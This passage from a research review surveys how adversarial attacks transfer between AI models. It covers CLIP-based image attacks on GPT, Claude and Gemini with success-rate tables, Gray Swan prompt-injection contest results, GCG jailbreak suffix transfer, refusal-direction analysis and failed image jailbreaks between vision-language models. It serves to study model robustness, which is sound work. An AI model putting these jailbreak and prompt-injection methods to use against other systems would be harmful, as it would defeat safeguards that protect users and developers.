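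Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it does not establish the fitted logarithmic law. It assumes that the source models are independent draws from one population of models, and that the best example for the T sources approaches the best example for the whole population. The gap in loss between the two then shrinks in proportion to 1/T as T goes to infinity. The experiments never used more than 64 sources, and these were public networks, many of them related and most trained on the same ImageNet pictures. The theorem is also about loss, and a loss that settles toward a floor would suggest a success rate that levels off, whereas a logarithm keeps rising. Liu and colleagues call the theorems "not directly related" to the measurements.

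For commercial chatbots that accept images, the attack used 12 CLIP encoders instead. CLIP models are trained to match pictures with captions, and their encoders turn a picture into a list of numbers that reflects what is in it. The attack alters an image so that its numbers move closer to those of a picture of the chosen object. The rates below are for ε = 16/255.

| Target model | Cat | Bird | Ship | Deer | Car |
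|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 79% | 74% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 83% | 82% | 82% | 50% |

The paper's headline success rate of more than 90% on GPT-4o holds for three of the five objects. The average across all five is 86%, and it falls to 47% when ε is halved. An attack counted as a success if the chatbot's description mentioned the chosen object, even if it also described the original picture correctly. Liu and colleagues also had a stricter measure, which doesn't count an attack as successful if the chatbot remarks on noise or poor image quality. They used it only at the smaller ε, where it gave rates about ten points lower.

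### Image attacks on the models of 2026

Image attacks still transfer to recent models at high rates. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five source models, three of them CLIP encoders, to alter 1,000 pictures with ε at 16/255. Each altered picture was meant to pass for a specific other picture. The chatbot under attack captioned both pictures, GPT-4o scored how similar the captions were, and a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. The table compares their attack with MPCAttack, the best earlier method on average.

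| Target model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (August 2026) | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
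| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 71.3% | 81.2% |

OpenAI's newer models resisted both attacks better than GPT-5.5 did. Google's and Anthropic's models showed no such trend. Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that a similar attack succeeded on 69.2% of pictures with Claude 4.6 and 76.5% with Claude 4.7. The choice of attack matters more than the model version. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, two older methods scored under 1% on each of the six earlier commercial models, while the new attack averaged 75.0%.

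Even the 75.0% warrants some caution, because Jia and colleagues chose the attack's settings by testing it on the same six models. In those tests, which used 100 pairs of pictures, the attack averaged 85.5%. Either chance or tuning could explain the ten extra points. The targets' answers also helped shape the attack, although far less directly than in the Amazon and Google experiments. The models tested in August were not used for tuning.

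Success rates depend heavily on the similarity score that counts as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results for a threshold of 0.9, at which the best attack succeeds on 3.3% of pictures with GPT-5.2, 3.8% with GPT-5.4, 4.0% with Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. Both papers test an older attack, FOA-Attack, on GPT-5.4. Its average similarity score is 0.30 in each, so the measurements agree closely, but its success rate is 29.6% at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.6% at 0.9. At 0.5, the chatbot gets the subject roughly right, but it rarely describes the altered picture just as it would the intended one.

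Getting a chatbot to misdescribe a picture is easier than getting it to write something harmful. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) attempted the latter with images made on the open-weight model Qwen-VL, with ε at 32/255, twice the usual limit. On average, the images worked 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemini figure is an average across four sets of requests, with rates from 11.4% to 58.7%. The three commercial models were already old when the paper appeared. Controlled experiments on open-weight models have mostly failed to make such images transfer.

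### Attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public contests in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser. Many of the attacks are prompt injections, instructions that the attacker hides in an email, a file or a web page for the agent to read. People write most of these by hand and test them on the commercial model itself, so the source model here is the one on which an attack first succeeded.

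*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. The organisers then tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on the others. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A single attack template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 58% of the tested behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

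In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report more detailed rates from a later contest, covering 15 models. They took 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded at least once and ran them again on every model, though models that cannot read images got only 2,449. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

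Those rates include attacks originally found on the model being tested. This makes little difference for most models, but it raises the rate for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% rate is about 67 successes. Of all the attacks tested, 44 came from Opus 4.5 itself, and at least half of the attacks from Claude models worked again on the model they came from. At least 22 of the 67 successes were therefore not transfer. Excluding Opus 4.5's own attacks, its rate is at most about 1.7%.

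The full grid of transfer rates is very lopsided. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries on every other model, while attacks that broke Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack has to exploit a deeper weakness to beat a robust model, and that other models share this weakness. A simpler explanation is that the Opus 4.5 attacks may transfer well partly because of the scenarios they come from, since contestants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, presumably the easier ones. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would separate the two explanations. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

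No public grid of this kind exists for the models of late 2026. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) but has not published transfer rates from it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closest, since it tests new models with attacks drawn from the contests. In November 2026 it estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. It doesn't break these figures down by the model on which each attack was found.

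Developers mostly publish robustness scores, which measure how often a model resists attacks, regardless of which model the attacks came from. These scores can't be converted into transfer rates. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct prompt injections and 97.13% against those hidden in outside material. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that the company now trains a model to find new attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI instead measures the cost of breaking a model's safeguards, which can't be converted into a transfer rate either. In July 2026, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those of Claude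 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

### Limits of testing closed systems

Adversarial examples may fail on a commercial system because of filtering or image processing outside the model. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen requests before they reached the model, while the API did not, so the filter may account for some of Claude 2's resistance. In Jia and colleagues' tests on 100 pairs, saving the images as JPEG files lowered the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a program that cleans up images lowered it to 58.7%. If a company added such a step without disclosing it, its model would appear more robust than it is.

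Companies can also change a system between tests. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their suffixes before publishing, and expected the printed examples to stop working. A tester who got 0% with the same suffixes a year later could not tell whether transfer had become rarer or the company had blocked those particular strings. The 0% scores of the seven existing methods on GPT-5 are similarly ambiguous, because OpenAI could have trained the model against attacks that were already public.

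The hardest thing to check is how closely the source model resembles the target. Papernot and colleagues attacked Amazon's classifier without knowing what type it was, and only later found documentation saying that it used logistic regression, the same technique as their best source model at 800 queries. Without that documentation, the 96.19% transfer rate would have looked like transfer between unrelated kinds of model. Google never disclosed the technique its service used. Adversarial examples made with CLIP encoders have also succeeded against GPT, Claude and Gemini, but these systems may contain similar encoders or may have been trained on many of the same images, and outsiders cannot check.

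## Controlled experiments on open-weight language models

Researchers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, without hidden filters or unannounced updates. They can also read its internal activity while it processes an adversarial example, which helps them work out why only some attacks transfer.

### Adversarial suffixes on 13 models

Zou and colleagues' results led many people to believe that a GCG suffix made on one model would work on most others. Meade and colleagues tested this on 13 open-weight models. They took three sets of source models from the earlier study (Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco) and made three suffixes on each set. They used a judge model, Llama-Guard, to score the replies, and averaged ΔASR over the three suffixes. They tried the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to make them, which made the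 test lenient in one respect.

The mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, but some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The three resistant models had all been trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. MPT and Guanaco had no such safety training. OpenChat-3.5-7B was an exception, because it also had no such training but the suffixes still failed on it.

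Meta's Llama2-7B-Chat and Saferpaca-7B, both built on the base version of Llama 2 7B, show how much safety training matters. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned Saferpaca-7B on ordinary instructions and 2,000 examples of safe behaviour. Without an attack, Llama2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies to five sets of requests, and Saferpaca-7B gave harmful replies to 2.1%. The researchers then tried suffixes from 21 sets of source models and kept the best result for each target. The best suffixes easily jailbroke Saferpaca-7B but had almost no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat.

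They also fine-tuned a model on Llama2-7B-Chat's own replies. Without an attack, only 0.2% of its replies were harmful, but GCG broke it within the first few steps of a direct search. A model can apparently learn to refuse without becoming robust. But Meta's safety training was probably far more extensive than either fine-tuning run, so these comparisons don't show that preference optimisation is the cause.

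Suffixes did not transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat in either direction, whereas in Zou and colleagues' tests, suffixes from Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. Belonging to the same family is therefore not enough for suffixes to transfer. The result from 13B to 7B is weak evidence, however, because the suffixes made on Llama2-13B-Chat rarely worked even on that model. Two of the three never worked, and the mean ΔASR was 4%, so the third must have worked on about 12% of the requests, or 3 out of 25.

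These results are consistent with Zou and colleagues' measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little to GPT-4, and they got similar rates on four of the older open-weight models. The two studies differ mainly in what they measured. Zou and colleagues often reported the best of several suffixes, which shows that a transferable suffix exists. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, which is a better guide to whether the next one will transfer. They conclude that most GCG runs fail to find a suffix that works on most other models, but they don't rule out suffixes that work on preference-trained models.

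GCG attacks made on small open-weight models also failed to transfer to GPT-5 in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). The paper used GCG to make prompt injections for AI agents and counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. A program checked for this, so no judge model could inflate the rate. Attacks made on Qwen3-4B succeeded 24.1% of the time on that same model. A method that queries the target directly did succeed against GPT-5, about 5% of the time.

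### Similarity between models

A shared family name is only a rough sign that two models are similar. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured similarity directly. They compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, for a total of 380 ordered pairs. Their 10,329 prompts combine 313 harmful requests with 33 known jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The researchers did not develop these prompts on any of the 20 models, so transfer here means only that a prompt that works on one model also works on another.

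To measure similarity, the researchers gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's representation, a list of numbers computed by one of its inner layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. The similarity score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in either. If the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A score of 0.5 requires agreement on about 67 of the 100, and few pairs of models reached it.

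Angell and colleagues then checked how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target model. Strength is the average score that a judge model gives to ten replies, and a prompt succeeds on the target if any of ten replies scores at least 0.5. They measured prediction with AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that fails. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

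AUROC measures how predictable transfer is, not how frequent it is. If only the 5 strongest prompts out of 1,000 work on one target and only the 500 strongest work on another, the AUROC is 1 in both cases. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which hides any difference between them.

Very similar models always had a high AUROC, while the AUROC for dissimilar models ranged from low to high. The link between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, and four of those pairs consist of close relatives (three versions of the 70B Llama, and two sizes of Qwen). Those four pairs could account for much of the trend.

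The researchers tested whether similarity causes transfer by training models to imitate how a model from another family replied to harmless requests. In all three cases, the imitator became more similar to the model it imitated, and prompts that were strong on the imitator worked more often on that model. Only the imitator was trained, so this gain came from it becoming a better predictor of which existing prompts work on the other model. New suffixes made on the imitators also transferred better than those made on the same models before training. Imitation changes more than the similarity score, so the experiment supports a causal link but does not fully isolate it.

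The results for success rates are more complicated than those for AUROC. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG transfer with a different similarity score, CKA. Within model families, more similar pairs had much higher success rates, with a rank correlation of +0.91 (+1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Across families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have lower success rates. Three other similarity scores also correlated positively with success rates within families and negatively across them.

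This is probably because success rates also depend on the target's robustness, which varies widely between families. Two otherwise similar models will rarely fail on the same suffixes if one of them rarely fails at all. AUROC largely removes this effect, so the two studies are compatible.

Wertheizer and colleagues also trained five models to represent harmful requests differently from another model. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of suffixes from other models fell from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also pushed the models toward refusing and weakened direct attacks in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, so greater general robustness could also explain the drop in transfer. When the researchers used only the part of the training that reduces similarity, attacks again nearly always failed, but the models also gave garbled replies to harmless requests and so couldn't have given much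 harmful help either.

### What a suffix changes inside the model

Even suffixes made on the same model differ widely in how well they transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They examined how the suffixes affect the refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues, 2024), which is a model's average representation of harmful requests minus its average representation of harmless ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

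If v is the refusal direction, a the representation of a request and a′ the representation of the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

a · v − a′ · v

The push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B, with the other factors at their averages. On Vicuna-13B, the strongest predictor was how far the request pointed in the refusal direction before the researchers added a suffix.

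How similar in meaning a new request was to the one a suffix was made for explained at most 4.8% of the variation in the suffix's success. The push and two other geometric measures together explained 19% to 69%.

There is less evidence that a bigger push causes success. When Ball and colleagues altered GCG to favour a large push, the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, and it fell below 1.4% at the strongest settings.

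Most of these results concern transfer from one request to another on a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with 9,900 combinations of suffix and request in each direction instead of 990,000. Suffixes from Llama worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to show any pattern.

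Ball and colleagues describe Llama as more aligned than Qwen, so the asymmetry resembles the one in Gray Swan's contests, where attacks that beat robust models transferred best. However, Qwen was the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes, so the asymmetry may be due more to Qwen's weakness than to especially good suffixes from Llama.

### Image jailbreaks between vision-language models

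A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. In a common design, a small connector network converts the output of a vision encoder, such as CLIP, into input for a language model, which writes the reply. Adversarial pictures transfer between classifiers, and some adversarial suffixes transfer between language models, so one might expect a picture that jailbreaks one vision-language model to work on others.

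*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open-weight models and found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred between them. Each optimised image jailbroke its source model but had little or no effect on others, even when the two shared a vision encoder or a language model. Images optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

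The exceptions were nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four models with the same starting weights and partly overlapping training data, and made an adversarial image using one of them. On the other three, a judge's score for harmful and helpful replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source model. Transfer also weakened as a single model trained further. An image made after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. With eight near-identical source models, transfer was almost complete, except to a model whose connector had gone through a separate first stage of training.

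The high transfer rates for altered pictures on GPT, Claude and Gemini don't contradict this, because those pictures only had to make the chatbot describe them incorrectly.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks on an input that all models share can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representations can do so only if the two models' representations line up. The paper proves this for a simple case. A network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network applies the same random rotation to both φ(x) and w, so it gives the same output as the first for every input. Any attack on x therefore does the same harm to both.

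Now suppose that the attacker adds a small change directly to the representation. The most harmful change of a given length points along w. In the second network, the same change no longer lines up with the weights. The harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where Q is the rotation and θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. R averages zero, because the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

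E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

At H = 4,096, a common figure for language models of about 7 billion parameters, this is 1.2%. Multiplying H by four only halves it. The chance of strong transfer falls much faster:

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

With the same H, the chance that |R| reaches even 10% is less than 3 in a billion. (The paper describes the average as falling exponentially, but by its own formula the average falls as 1/√H. Only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially.)

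Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a random rotation, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Adversarial changes to the pixels transferred between the classifiers, but changes to their inner layers mostly did not. For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors fed straight into the model in place of tokens. These transferred between 13 closely related versions of one Llama model, but rarely between independently developed models.

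Similarity scores such as CKA can miss this kind of mismatch because they ignore rotation. Some independently developed models had a CKA of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, even though their representations pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine below 0.05. Among the related Llama versions, the cosine was above 0.9. The score that Angell and colleagues used also ignores rotation. Ignoring it is reasonable for text prompts, which every model receives in the same form, but not for attacks on representations.

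Although every vision-language model receives the same pixels, Gupta and colleagues argue that an image attack is an attack on representations, because the language model receives only the output of a connector, which differs from model to model. Two of their experiments support this. Text suffixes made on pairs of vision-language models transferred to others, though the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Attacks also transferred when the researchers bypassed the connector and altered the numbers entering the language model.

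The explanation does not account for why adversarial images transfer between image classifiers, which also turn pixels into their own internal representations. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker so many options that the search can easily find one that works only on its source models. A 20-token suffix has around 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. This would also explain why breaking eight models took no more steps than breaking one. The two explanations are compatible, and neither study tested them against each other.

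### Model size

The effect of size on transfer depends on whether the source model, the target model or both are larger.

The clearest figures on source models measure the success of direct attacks, not transfer. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG succeeded on 62.6% of requests to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% to a Llama model with 1 billion and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B. The three models come from different families, so their training could explain much of the drop. The searches were also short, at 200 steps, which may suit small models better. If larger sources are harder to break, an attacker will get fewer working suffixes from them, but those suffixes could still transfer well. In Angell and colleagues' imitation experiments, the larger imitators produced especially transferable suffixes, though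 there were only three pairs of models.

Transfer of adversarial suffixes varies by the target model's family. Suffixes from Vicuna-7B also worked on larger Vicuna models, but those from Llama2-7B-Chat failed on the 13B version. The target's size isn't decisive, because Qwen-2.5-3B was much more vulnerable than the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

The main evidence on transfer between larger models is Angell and colleagues' result for models of at least 14 billion parameters, which concerns how predictable transfer is. Some researchers argue that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues suggest that, if so, even attacks on representations might eventually transfer widely. However, their proof suggests that these attacks transfer less well as models grow if the models' representations don't line up, because larger models usually have a larger H. They did not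 measure which effect is stronger.
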